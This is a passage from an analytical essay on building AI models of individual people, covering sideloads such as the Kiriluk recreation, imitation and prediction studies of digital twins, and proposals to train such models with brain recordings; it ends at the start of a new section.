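Turchin could correct his own model, but Igor Kiriluk, a Russian scientist who campaigned for using technology to overcome death, died suddenly in September 2022, before work on his began. *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk*, a 2026 post, describes a sideload that its developer began building that January with the agreement of Kiriluk's mother. The post lists among the sources 2,000 pages of private messages, 1,300 pages of scientific publications, and his mother's memories, recordings and photographs, but there was no diary to use because Kiriluk never kept one.

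The result is an agent that can act without waiting for a message. Every half hour it restarts and considers what to do next. It stores all its conversations and keeps a list of facts that takes priority over the original records. Before the developer added this list, friends could tell the model that one of its articles had already come out, and it would agree but later talk about finishing it. Claude plans each reply, Gemini drafts it using the records, and Claude edits the draft. When Claude did all the writing, the text was too tidy to sound like Kiriluk.

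His close friend Sergey Kamenev wrote that the model was accurate about Kiriluk's "style, slang, and area of interests". But Kamenev knew he was talking to a model, and the project had begun after he dreamed that one existed, so he was not a neutral judge. Other people reacted badly, mostly because of their religious beliefs or views on consciousness, so their reactions are also weak evidence about how closely the model resembles Kiriluk. The developer acknowledges that the model often forgets things, keeps returning to Kiriluk's unfinished PhD, and needs manual corrections every day.

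Nobody can check the model's output about Kiriluk's private thoughts. Some of its apparent inner life doesn't come from his records, because the program chooses bodily sensations and states of mind partly at random and waits a set number of replies before repeating one. The model has also generated nine articles. Readers can judge their quality but can't ask Kiriluk whether he would have written them.

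### Why sounding right is weak evidence of thinking right

These four projects tested quite different things:

| Model | Style | Stated opinions | Recall of facts | New ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Blind test by experts | Same test, mixed with style | No test | No test |
| Prize-winning authors | Blind test by 544 readers | No test | No test | No test |
| Turchin | Own estimate, 20 percent | No separate test | Own estimate, 70 percent | Own estimate, near zero |
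| Kiriluk | Friends' impressions | No test | Daily corrections, no score | Nine articles, nothing to compare them with |

The evidence is strongest for style, which is also the easiest of the four to learn. Every sentence the columnist published shows how she wrote, so a model has 1.5 million words to learn her style from. But if each of her roughly 1,500 columns reached one conclusion, the model has only about 1,500 examples of her judgement, and perhaps five of them bear on what a family should do with a house. A model trained to predict her next word can therefore do very well while learning little about how she made decisions.

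Suppose two models built from a columnist's writing each write a column in her voice about whether her family should sell their house. One concludes that they should sell it and the other that they should keep it. The columns might differ by only a few sentences, and her editor might print either, but at least one model is wrong about what she would conclude. Both would still pass a style test. Passing is evidence that a model reasons like her only if a model that reasons differently would be less likely to pass.

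Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the reasons judges gave when assessing imitations of prize-winning authors. Experts discussed narrative voice, imagery, syntax and the characters' inner lives, while general readers mostly wanted text that flowed and was easy to follow. These are sensible reasons to prefer a passage, but they have little bearing on whether a model could predict what Rushdie would think about a new question.

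There is also some direct evidence that the models best at imitating a person's style are not always the best at predicting their opinions. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment called the Individual Turing Test, which used ten years of a volunteer's private messages. People who knew the volunteer ranked possible replies by how likely the volunteer was to have sent them. Fine-tuned models were better at everyday chat, but models that looked up relevant old messages were better at opinions and preferences. The failures with bloggers and reviewers may therefore be less damaging than they seem, because a model that writes nothing like someone could still be right about what they think.

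Deng and Liu (2026), in *The Relic Condition*, tried to directly copy the reasoning of two scholars of cultural heritage. From each scholar's published work, they extracted rules for how that scholar defines concepts, weighs evidence and builds arguments, then had a language model follow them, making one bot per scholar. Three senior academics assessed the bots' peer reviews, supervision and lectures, and put both bots at the level of a senior lecturer in Australia or higher. They also found one bot stricter about concepts and the other better at turning ideas into research plans, which fits how the two scholars are known to work.

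This is probably the best sign so far that a model can learn an individual's way of reasoning from publications, but it is indirect. A good language model can write a competent peer review without imitating anybody, and high marks for quality don't show that the scholar would have reached the same verdict on the paper. To test that, Deng and Liu would need the scholars' own reviews of the same papers, just as Dennett answered the same ten questions as his model.

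### Who should judge the likeness

Self-assessment is unreliable partly because people know which answers came from the model and want it to succeed. Turchin points out that people also quickly lose the ability to tell "me" from "not me", and that someone who talks to their own model for long enough may start to talk like it. The likeness would then improve without any change to the model.

Using an AI as the judge has problems too. Sawant had an AI list each blogger's distinctive traits and look for them in the imitations. The most successful type of imitation showed 54 percent of the traits, but the bloggers' own posts showed only 43 percent, so the score is measuring something other than how closely a text resembles the blogger's writing.

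People who know the person but don't know which text is real are better judges, and they are harder to fool than strangers. In the Individual Turing Test, the models failed when the volunteer's acquaintances judged them and did far better when strangers did.

Wellyanto and colleagues designed a live version, the Personal Imitation Game. A judge exchanges messages for up to ten minutes with two players, one of whom is the target and the other an impersonator. All three discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid giveaway questions, such as what someone gave the judge for a birthday. The team then built an AI player to imitate one of its members, using ten years of that member's messages, and recruited 20 of the member's friends and colleagues.

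When the AI played against the real person, judges identified the person in 13 of 20 rounds. In ten other rounds, the AI played against a friend who was also pretending to be the target, and judges picked the AI in seven. Neither result is distinguishable from chance. With only 20 rounds, 13 correct answers are consistent with a true rate of about 43 to 82 percent. Friends might be unable to tell the AI from the person, or they might get it right four times in five, about as often as the Dennett experts probably would have.

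Even so, this is the strongest evidence yet that a person model can pass for that person in text conversations with people who know them. The target was not a famous author, which suggests that a long archive of ordinary messages can be enough to fool friends for ten minutes, even if authorship software would have caught the imitation. Nobody knows how long a copy could keep fooling them. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) found no study in which judges talked to a copy over weeks or months. Over that time, it would start to matter if the copy forgot earlier conversations, which long-term users of AI companions already often complain about.

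However, only the person being modeled, not their friends, can confirm what they privately think, and the most reliable method is to record their answers before the model gives its own. If the person has died, the developer can test the model on writing left out of its training data. The columnist's editor could leave out her last year of columns, give the model the subject of each one, and count how often it reached her conclusion. Kiriluk's 2,000 pages of messages would have allowed a similar test, comparing the model's replies to his friends with the ones he actually sent.

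## Predicting people in situations they were not asked about

Holding back the columnist's last year of columns would test a model on the kind of question she answered every week. Her daughter's question about the house is harder, because the columnist never wrote about selling it and may never have considered it, so a model has to extrapolate from its data about her.

Two studies have tested whether person models can predict people in situations they were not asked about. In both, the models did better when given information about the person. But much of their accuracy came from general information about people, and extra detail about the person often added little.

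### Nineteen new studies of the same people

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked more than 2,000 Americans roughly 500 questions each. The questions covered personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and well-known psychology experiments, and took about two and a half hours to answer. A language model given most of a participant's answers in its prompt predicted the rest with 72 percent accuracy, for a normalised accuracy of 0.88.

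Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies, which they registered in advance. The 1,784 people who took part answered questions on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news story or apply for a particular job. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions in each person's place, using that person's original answers. The team calls these person models digital twins, and scores them by how far they miss:

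accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| ÷ range of the scale

If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. For each outcome, the team also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
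| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the original answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers, an improvement of 0.119. GPT-4.1 achieved 0.105 of that improvement without any information about the person. Facts such as age, income and political party added 0.012. The other 486 or so answers added 0.002, which is not statistically significant.

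The correlation of 0.20 is low too, and means that the twins account for only about 4 percent of the variation between people. But it is clearly higher than the correlation for demographics alone, so the extra answers helped the model rank people. Peng and colleagues explain how ranking can improve when accuracy doesn't. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both. Given their full records, it might predict 3 and 5, which is the right order but still wrong by one point each time. In the same way, a model might correctly predict that the columnist was more willing to sell a house than most women of her age, and still be wrong about whether she would have sold hers.

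### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues found that the twins differed from people in five ways. They call the first insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers were also closer to those GPT-4.1 gave with no personal information than to those of the person each twin modeled.

The second is stereotyping. Adding the full record to the demographic facts changed the twins' answers by an average of 13 percent of the scale, but their average distance from the person's real answer only fell from 25.4 to 25.2 percent.

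The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, which the team calls representation bias. The twins' answers also showed ideological biases, including more trust in other people and less worry about hiring algorithms and targeted advertising than the participants expressed.

The last distortion is hyper-rationality. For example, the twins knew far more than the participants about the fees companies charge. They were also less prone to some well-known biases, unless the experiment was famous. In a new experiment on green energy, making the green plan the default made participants more likely to end up with it, but not their twins. In a classic experiment on organ donation, the twins showed a strong default effect and the participants showed none. Reminders about accuracy made the twins choosier about which entertaining headlines to share,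 as earlier research on political headlines would suggest, but didn't make the participants choosier.

In these cases GPT-4.1 seems to have reproduced the published literature instead of predicting what the participants would do. A model's success on a famous experiment is therefore poor evidence that it can predict behavior in a new situation.

People also find it hard to tell where a twin will go wrong. Peng and colleagues asked 68 academics, managers and students to predict the results of five of the experiments. The 95 percent confidence interval around their average prediction contained the human result in all five experiments but the twins' result in only two.

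### More data, other models and Centaur

The obvious remedies made little difference. A summary about a tenth as long as the full record worked roughly as well. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3 Pro and a copy of GPT-4.1 that the team fine-tuned on the original answers did no better than GPT-4.1. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with random variation turned off.

Centaur looked like a better candidate because its developers had trained it specifically on human behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. According to *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025), Centaur predicted those choices better than every model built for a single task.

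Twins built on Centaur were more accurate than those built on Llama but less accurate than those built on GPT-4.1. The comparison put Centaur at a slight disadvantage, because it had been trained to answer one question at a time rather than whole questionnaires, and had not been trained to use a description of a person.

Pirolli objects that Centaur models behaviour without modelling the thinking behind it. If so, it should do badly on tasks unlike those it was trained on. Some evidence against this comes from Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), who found in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* that Centaur also predicted people better than its base model did on tasks outside its training data. But that improvement might come entirely from what Centaur learned about people in general.

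Peng and colleagues compared the twins with XGBoost, a standard statistical method that learns from examples, to find out whether the records or the language model limited the twins' accuracy. Unlike the twins, XGBoost was trained on other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Even when it was trained on 650 participants, its correlation with people's answers stayed below 0.29. The twins did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 participants.

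This suggests that GPT-4.1 used the records reasonably well, and that they contained limited information about these outcomes. The 0.29 isn't a hard limit, since 650 examples are few for learning which of 500 answers matter, and XGBoost might improve with thousands. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), which uses the same dataset, argues that the problem is working out which past answers matter for a new question and how they should affect the prediction. If so, better models could improve the predictions more than the XGBoost comparison suggests.

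### What if one condition changed?

A questionnaire mostly records what people answer, not why. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) covers reasons as well. The researchers recruited more than 120 people and kept the 54 who passed their quality checks. These participants rated their support from 1 to 10 for policies on healthcare, surveillance cameras and housing density, and rated how much various reasons mattered to them. The researchers then changed one condition and asked for new ratings. In one example, the authorities would keep camera footage for only two days and check it only after a problem.

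A chatbot also interviewed each participant about the reasons for their views. It asked them to think aloud and followed up on their answers. Each interview contained 8 to 20 questions and answers.

The resulting test has 1,742 items. In 356 of them, a model reads the interview and infers something the person already believes, such as whether more reliable technology would make them more favourable to cameras. In the other 1,386, it predicts their ratings after the change. A prediction counts as correct if it is within two points on the ten-point scale, or one point on the five-point scale for reasons.

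| Percentage correct | Present beliefs | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 51.9 | 43.1 |
| The most common answer every time | 65.8 | 58.2 |
| Best model | 77.6 | 68.6 |
| Participants two weeks later | 84.8 | 85.7 |

The best models therefore had a normalised accuracy of 0.91 on present beliefs and 0.80 on new situations. But giving the most common answer every time would have scored 0.78 and 0.68. A fairer measure is how much of the distance between that strategy and the participants' own consistency a model covers:

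present beliefs: (77.6 − 65.8) ÷ (84.8 − 65.8) ≈ 0.62

new situations: (68.6 − 58.2) ÷ (85.7 − 58.2) ≈ 0.38

The retest figures come from only 13 people, so these fractions are rough. But the difference is large, and random answers to the hypothetical questions can't explain it, since people repeated those answers as reliably as the others.

Participants' own answers helped GPT-4o predict their responses. It got 40 percent of the new situations right when it knew only someone's demographics, 63 percent with that person's interview and survey answers, and 39 percent with another participant's interview. But always choosing the most common answer gets 58 percent, so most of GPT-4o's improvement only brought it level with a method that ignores the person.

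GPT-4o also did poorly when it had to predict someone's views on one topic from their interview about another. It scored 45 percent on new situations and 59 percent on present beliefs, and the latter was almost the same as with demographics alone. Li and colleagues conclude that the models match related statements within a topic and don't form a consistent picture of how the person reasons. That is a bad sign for the columnist's daughter, because most of her mother's columns were not about houses.

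### Why longer interviews didn't reliably help

Using the full interview instead of five questions and answers raised accuracy on present beliefs by about 5 points, though the sample is too small to be sure of the increase. Accuracy on new situations changed by no more than a point. Huxiu's *麻省理工：靠访谈让AI模拟真人，这条路能走多远？* (2026), an article about the study, reports that accuracy fell for one model, Qwen2.5-32B, from 61.8 to 59.0 percent.

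Li and colleagues found that many participants gave their decisive reasons early and later answers mostly elaborated on them. Removing or moving the important answers harmed predictions more than replacing later ones with unrelated text. On two of the three topics, longer interviews made a model more confident in its wrong predictions.

A longer interview helps a model predict a person's present beliefs because it covers more of them. If the chatbot asks about cost, for example, the model no longer has to infer the person's view of it. But even an interview that covers every consideration may not show how the person would trade one off against another.

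This probably also explains why the models were worse at predicting whether people would change their minds than at predicting the direction of a change. On healthcare, GPT-4o scored 89 percent on direction but only 49 percent on whether people would change their minds. Qwen2.5-32B scored 84 and 33 percent. Both tended to predict that people would keep their existing views.

Suppose two people rate their support for cameras at 3 out of 10, and both say they worry about privacy. After hearing that the footage will be deleted within two days, one moves to 6 and the other stays at 3. A model can predict that any change will be towards more support without knowing anything about either person. To predict which of them will change, it needs to know how much reassurance each one needs, and their interviews may be almost identical. Huxiu describes this as a threshold for changing one's mind, which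 is harder to infer from what people say than the things they care about. For example, a person's rating of privacy as 4 out of 5 in importance doesn't show how much reassurance they would need.

### Three possible causes

One possible cause is post-training, which turns a base language model into a chat assistant. It rewards the model for following instructions and giving helpful, correct answers, and it makes the answers more alike. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared three base models with their assistant versions on 59 survey questions about the economy. When the models answered as individual members of the public, the base models matched the real spread of opinion better in every comparison. The assistants' wording was 8 to 14 times as repetitive, and their answers showed differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans that were roughly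 twice the real size. This resembles the twins' combination of too little variety and too much stereotyping.

The assistants still have the information, since they were generally better than the base models at estimating what percentage of people would choose each answer. But they are bad at giving individual answers in those proportions. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tracked this problem through one family of models and found that it got worse at each stage of post-training. *SimBench* (2025) found that assistants do worst on questions where people disagree most, while base models do better on them.

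A second possible cause is that assistants are trained to answer correctly, while people forget facts, misjudge odds and answer carelessly. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), researchers scored written answers from 0 for intuitive to 4 for deliberate. The twins' answers were more deliberate than those of the people they represented, whether the twins were built on Gemini or GPT-5-mini.

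The third is that the records contain people's answers but not how they weighed the considerations behind their answers, so no model could recover enough from the records.

All three probably contribute, but the low correlation in Peng's study points mainly to the third. If post-training pulled every twin's answer towards the average by the same proportion, and extra knowledge moved them all by the same amount, the correlation with people's answers would stay the same:

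correlation(a + b × twin, person) = correlation(twin, person), for any positive b

Here b is the narrowing and a is the shift. Both would make the twins less accurate, but people with higher answers would still have twins with higher answers. In practice the effects aren't this uniform, and if narrowing made every twin give the same answer, no correlation would be left. But the twins' answers did vary, and the variation mostly didn't match the variation in people's answers. XGBoost, which has no post-training or outside knowledge, also did badly with the same records.

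Experiments by Binz and colleagues in 2026 allow a more direct check of whether post-training prevents models from using personal information. They tested models on Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. In almost every comparison, base models predicted people's choices better than the assistants made from them. But adding facts such as age, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores barely helped either kind of model. If post-training were the obstacle, the base models should have benefited. This evidence is limited, because those facts contain much less information than a long interview, and the transcripts already showed how each participant behaved.

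Some evidence also suggests that better records help. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) describes language models built to answer as 1,052 real people, and its latest version applies Peng's five benchmarks to them. Unlike Peng's twins, models built from people's detailed accounts of themselves matched the participants more closely than they matched the base model. In *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, Madden (2025) thinks high-quality personal data collected over time is the real bottleneck for models of individuals.

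If the records lack information about how people weigh things up, researchers could collect it directly. They could ask each person to make several dozen difficult choices, such as how much extra rent they would pay to avoid a camera on their street, and then test the same language model with and without those choices. If the added choices helped the model predict who changes their mind, that would mean the records were the problem; if they didn't, the problem would more likely be the model.

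### Have newer models closed the gap?

The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and AI has improved a lot since then. Stronger models should be better at finding the few relevant remarks in a long interview, and may be better at answering without using knowledge the person lacks.

So far, newer models have not been consistently better at predicting people in new situations. In Peng's study, Gemini 3 Pro, one of the most recent models tested, did no better than GPT-4.1. In HugAgent, GPT-5.1 beat the older GPT-4o by 4 points on new situations but was slightly worse on present beliefs. Llama 3.3, from 2024, came within about a point of the best score on new situations. Binz and colleagues found that base models get better at predicting people with each generation, but that post-training also reduces this ability by more. In the Qwen family, the loss is still small but grew from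 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem in attempts to predict people's personality scores from their writing. Many models had low average errors only because their predictions stayed close to the population average. The most convincing exception was GPT-4, an older model.

Nothing in these results suggests that the gap has closed, but we can't infer from them how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. Peng and colleagues have published their data and code, so repeating their tests with a current model would be fairly easy. The main difficulty is that the participants' answers may be in the model's training data. If they are, researchers would have to invite the same people back for a twentieth study.

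## Learning from recorded behaviour and brain activity

Brain recordings might show how people weigh one consideration against another if interviews don't, so developers could try to improve a model of a person by training it on both. Other proposals start from emulation and use machine learning to avoid most of the neuroscience. However, most working systems so far model brains in general, which limits what we can learn from them about copying a particular person.

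### Using brains to train networks

Branwen wrote in 2018 that designing AI from scratch and emulating a brain are not the only two options. *WBE and DRL* develops a Reddit commenter's idea for a middle route, in which developers train an ordinary neural network with measurements of people as extra targets.

An image-recognition network usually learns from labels such as "cat". One label out of 1,000 carries at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. But a person looking at the same photograph also moves their eyes to the parts that matter, and their brain responds in a pattern that an fMRI scanner can partly record by tracking blood flow. In the simplest version of the idea, training would reduce the sum

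total error = error on the task + λ × mismatch with the human recordings

where λ sets how much the recordings count. For example, eye tracking could teach a driving network which parts of a road people watch, so that it wouldn't have to work this out from scratch. EEG, which picks up the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, could serve as a description of a piece of music.

Branwen wanted to capture the method that all brains share. Training would therefore adjust one network slightly towards each of many people's recordings in turn, so the result would not imitate anyone in particular. Branwen thought it "quite plausible" that such a network could reach general AI "long before any WBE does". Deep learning was already powerful without brain data, while whole-brain emulation would need a scan and far more computing power.

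Deep learning did pull far ahead of emulation, but brain data had little to do with it. Donoso writes in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that language models are never trained on brain scans. Branwen had suspected that a simpler method with a larger amount of ordinary data would usually work better, and this caveat has proved more accurate than the forecast.

The idea still has supporters. Donoso, who works for a neurotechnology company, wants to add brain recordings to the training of general-purpose models. The company Netholabs records behaviour and brain activity in living systems to train AI that learns more efficiently. Like Branwen, both are mainly trying to build better AI rather than copies of individuals.

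### Copying a mouse from its behaviour

In May 2023 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports ambitious technologies, held a workshop in Oxfordshire on speeding up brain emulation. Branwen joined a group there, along with the AI researcher Jacob Cannell, that worked on "lo-fi uploading". This means training a network to behave like a particular animal or person without simulating every neuron. The group proposed to begin with a mouse:

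1. Cameras and microphones record the mouse's entire life, including what it encounters and what it does.
2. Developers build a virtual copy of the mouse's body and surroundings, then train a network to control the body. The training algorithm compares the virtual mouse's movements with the real one's and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. This requires a differentiable simulation, which means that the computer can calculate how a small change to any of the network's weights would alter the movements.
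3. A laboratory scans the mouse's brain, and a second network learns to predict the first network's weights from the scan.
4. For later mice, developers combine the two methods, using the scan to set most of the weights and any recordings to refine them.

According to the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the group would test the copy by giving a two-year-old mouse new tasks and checking whether the copy reacted in the same way. The mouse would have to do the tasks before the scan, which destroys its brain.

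The third step would need many mice, because each mouse provides only one scan paired with one set of weights. Two networks can also behave identically with very different weights, which would leave the network trained on these pairs with no consistent pattern to learn. Developers could reduce this problem by starting every mouse's network from the same trained base.

The group estimated the cost at around $10 million. That seems too low, since Schons expects a wiring diagram of one mouse brain to cost at least $100 million. A shorter summary by the Foresight Institute mentions scanning only selected parts in high resolution, which would reduce the cost. Participants ranked the project sixth out of eight, and only the top three received grants, the largest being $3,000.

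Some researchers have since collected similar data on a smaller scale. *Towards foundation models of naturalistic collective social‑neural dynamics* describes 17 groups of three or four mice that were filmed continuously for a week, about 1 percent of a two-year life, while wireless devices recorded their brain activity.

### Why a mouse is a difficult teacher

The second step is a form of knowledge distillation, in which developers train one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Both are usually neural networks. Given a photograph of a husky, the teacher might assign a probability of 90 percent to "husky", 9 percent to "wolf" and 1 percent to everything else. A label would give the student only the word "husky", but the percentages also show that huskies look like wolves. A small student that matches the teacher's percentages on enough photographs can acquire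 much of a large teacher's ability, even though its weights are different.

Distilling a mouse is harder. Developers can give an artificial teacher any photograph they like and read off every percentage. A mouse at a fork in a tunnel simply goes left or right, and the video doesn't show that it had a 9 percent chance of going the other way. Estimating that figure to within about one percentage point would take roughly

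0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 820

identical trials, and the mouse would know the tunnel well long before the last one. People are no easier, because most of their important decisions happen only once.

Brain recordings might supply some of the missing information, for example by showing that the mouse nearly turned right. *A theory of neural emulators* (Mitelut, 2024) proposes training networks to predict an animal's brain activity and behaviour together, without a connectome or any rules for how neurons work. Mitelut expects the networks to become more accurate with more data and finer recordings, but doubts that current fMRI data would be enough on its own.

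Mitelut calculates that recording 15 rodents for two years, at 128 sites in each brain and 1,000 times a second, would produce around 100 trillion readings:

15 × 128 × 1,000 × (6.3 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴

Mitelut compares this with an estimate of the number of tokens used to train GPT-4. The comparison overstates how much information the rodent data contains, because readings a millisecond apart are often nearly identical and add much less than another word of text. Mitelut has also worked on recording rodents' natural behaviour for weeks at a time, and proposes a version of the Turing test to judge whether the resulting models are accurate enough.

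The theory also conjectures that a good enough predictor would be conscious. Mitelut's evidence is that surgeons can produce emotions, images and an urge to act by electrically stimulating the brains of awake patients, so these experiences don't depend on their usual causes. But these experiments all stimulate living brains, so they don't show that a computer predicting the same activity would have the experiences.

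### Digital twins of brains

The most successful models of this kind predict how neurons respond when an animal sees something. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes a model that researchers trained on the brain activity of eight mice watching action films such as *Mad Max*. With a little extra training on an individual mouse, the model could predict how that mouse's neurons would respond to new videos. This is much like fine-tuning a base language model on one person's writing, and it is good evidence that a shared model reduces the data needed from each individual. However, the model covers the visual cortex and does not predict the mouse's decisions.

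*OmniMouse* extended the approach to 3.1 million neurons in 73 mice. More data reliably improved the predictions, but making the model larger soon stopped helping. So the shortage of recordings is still the main limit, even for one region of a mouse's brain.

In March 2026, Meta released TRIBE v2, a model that predicts human brain activity. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) reports that the model can predict fMRI responses to new films and sounds, including in people it was not trained on. According to The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images*, its predictions were closer to the group average than most individuals' own scans were. This is useful to neuroscientists, who would otherwise have to average many noisy scans, but the group average is the wrong target for copying a person because it leaves out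 how that person differs from others.

Stanford University announced the largest of these projects, a plan to build a digital twin of the human brain, on 2 November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team wants to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

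| Project | Individuals | Hours of recording | Hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's mouse visual cortex | 8 | 15 | 2 |
| TRIBE v2 | 720 | 1,000 | 1.4 |
| Stanford's human brain (planned) | 100 | 14,000 | 140 |

Participants will watch and listen to everyday scenes, do memory and attention tasks, and describe what they experienced. A powerful fMRI scanner will locate brain activity to within about a millimetre, and a wearable helmet that detects the brain's magnetic fields will time it to within a thousandth of a second. Chan (2026), in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, reported on 11 November that the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants.

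The Transmitter reports doubts about whether the project is feasible and how useful it would be to science. Neuroscientists also disagree about the whole approach. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) covers an exchange between Patrick Mineault and Bing Wen Brunton, whose team made a virtual fly walk with a worm's connectome. They debated whether a model that predicts brain activity also explains it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. A model of a person needs to predict accurately, even if it doesn't explain what it predicts.

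Resolution is a more serious problem for anyone hoping to copy an individual. Even at a millimetre, the scanner picks up only the combined effect of thousands of neurons on blood flow. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) hypothesises that a model trained to match both kinds of recording, as well as behaviour, could infer finer detail than either shows. Such a model might well fill in what is typical of human brains, but it seems much less likely to recover the details that distinguish one brain from another, because many different arrangements of neurons would produce the same combined effect.

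Stanford's digital brain project isn't trying to model individual people. Dan Yamins, a computer scientist and psychologist on the project, told Weiler in *Building AI simulations of the human brain* that doing so is well beyond current abilities and that the digital brain won't have a personality. He also doesn't expect it to match people at complex decisions about major life events.

### Would brain recordings improve a person model?

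Donoso's argument for using brain data is that all voluntary actions begin in the brain, so recordings could contain information that never shows up in what people do or write. For a person model, the useful part is

gain = H(next choice | records) − H(next choice | records and brain recordings)

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. If a person's words already contain everything relevant in the scans, the gain is zero, however good the scanner.

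There is some reason to expect brain scans to add information that recorded behaviour lacks. Donoso cites experiments in which activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, tracked how much people valued an option and how confident they were. If the two people who gave surveillance cameras the same low rating for the same reason were scanned while hearing that the footage would be deleted, the scans might show that one found this much more reassuring than the other.

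But an interviewer could ask them how reassuring they find it. A scan is worth the expense only if it reveals something a few well-chosen questions would not, perhaps because people don't know the answer or don't want to give it.

Research on predicting behaviour from brain activity often doesn't test whether brain data improves predictions of an individual's choices beyond what other sources provide. *BrainPFN* (2026) uses fMRI to predict individuals' scores on cognitive and behavioural measures, but a scan could predict these scores well and still add nothing to a long interview. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *NeuroForecasting* covers work that uses the brain activity of a few people to forecast which videos will go viral. Forecasting what crowds will watch may not make those few people's own choices any easier to predict.

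A direct test would give the same language model each person's interviews, with and without their brain recordings, and compare its predictions of their later choices. A third version should add somebody else's recordings instead, in case any brain data helps by showing how people in general respond. Stanford's data could suit this test, because 140 hours is a lot for one person and the project intends to share its data with other researchers. Researchers would only need to ask the participants to make some difficult choices outside the scanner.

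### Is matching behaviour enough?

Lo-fi uploading aims for functional equivalence, meaning the copy would do the same thing as the original in every situation. That would be enough for passing as someone in text, predicting their choices or doing their job. But recordings cover only the situations that arose.

Suppose a laboratory mouse has never met a cat. Two networks could both match every recorded minute of its life and still differ on whether the virtual mouse freezes or runs when a cat appears. The training data would give no reason to prefer either network. Turchin described the same inverse problem for written records.

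This is less worrying than it sounds because, as Yamins describes, networks trained to recognise images or process language develop internal activity that resembles the brain's, even without training on brain data. Yamins infers that there are few ways to do what brains do. If so, a network that matches a mouse on enough difficult tasks may have to work in roughly the same way, and would then probably behave like a mouse in new situations too.

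This is a good argument for abilities that all mice share, but a poor one for individual differences. A timid mouse and a bold one can both learn the same maze, so a network that learns it could resemble either. Similarly, a network that writes good columns could resemble either of two equally good columnists who would make different decisions about a house.

Brain recordings narrow the possibilities but don't remove the problem. A mouse that has never met a cat has never had the brain activity that a cat would cause, so no recording can contain it. But the circuits that would make the mouse freeze or run are already in its brain, even if it has never used them. This is the best reason for including a scan of its wiring in the lo-fi plan. The network that takes the scans as input would still have to learn which wiring leads to freezing, so some of the other mice would need to have been filmed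 meeting a cat.

The plan to test the copy on new tasks is sensible, but the test should be whether a mouse's own copy predicts it better than another mouse's copy does. Laboratory mice of one strain are almost genetically identical and live in similar cages, so a copy of any one of them might predict the others well.

### How hybrids change the order

If text alone is enough for a person model to pass a test, adding brain recordings can't make it pass sooner. Recordings could matter for predicting people's choices as accurately as people repeat them, if better interviews aren't enough. But using them would give up much of the person model's head start, because nobody collects 140 hours of brain scans in ordinary life. Eye tracking may be an exception, since Branwen expected virtual-reality headsets to gather thousands of hours of it at no extra cost.

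Hybrids could do more to speed up emulation. In *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, a later proposal, Branwen suggests training one large model on every available kind of data from many brains, with a separate module for each region. Each module would learn to reproduce the detailed data from its region, and together they would have to produce the right overall signals, such as an EEG. To copy a particular person, a laboratory would then scan only the regions that best distinguish that person from others, covering as many as its budget allowed. If 1 percent of the brain were enough, the lowest estimate for the scan would fall from 16,000 microscope-years to 160.

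This approach would also replace much of functionalization with training, because the model would learn how neurons behave from data. That is attractive, but nobody knows how much data the training would take. Most existing data comes from different animals, such as an EEG from one mouse and part of a connectome from another, and there is hardly any detailed data on large parts of the brain. Branwen also admits to "furiously handwaving" about how to train the modules to work together.

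A person model would therefore still come first, because the shared brain model needs detailed scans that don't exist yet. But the wait for something more faithful might be much shorter than the estimates for full emulation. The two approaches could be combined in the columnist's case. It is too late to record her brain activity, but the laboratory has her brain and her editor has 1.5 million of her words. Researchers could build a model from the words and find the questions on which its predictions were least certain, including the one about the house. The laboratory could then scan the brain regions most likely to settle them.

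## Whether a model of a person is useful once general AI exists

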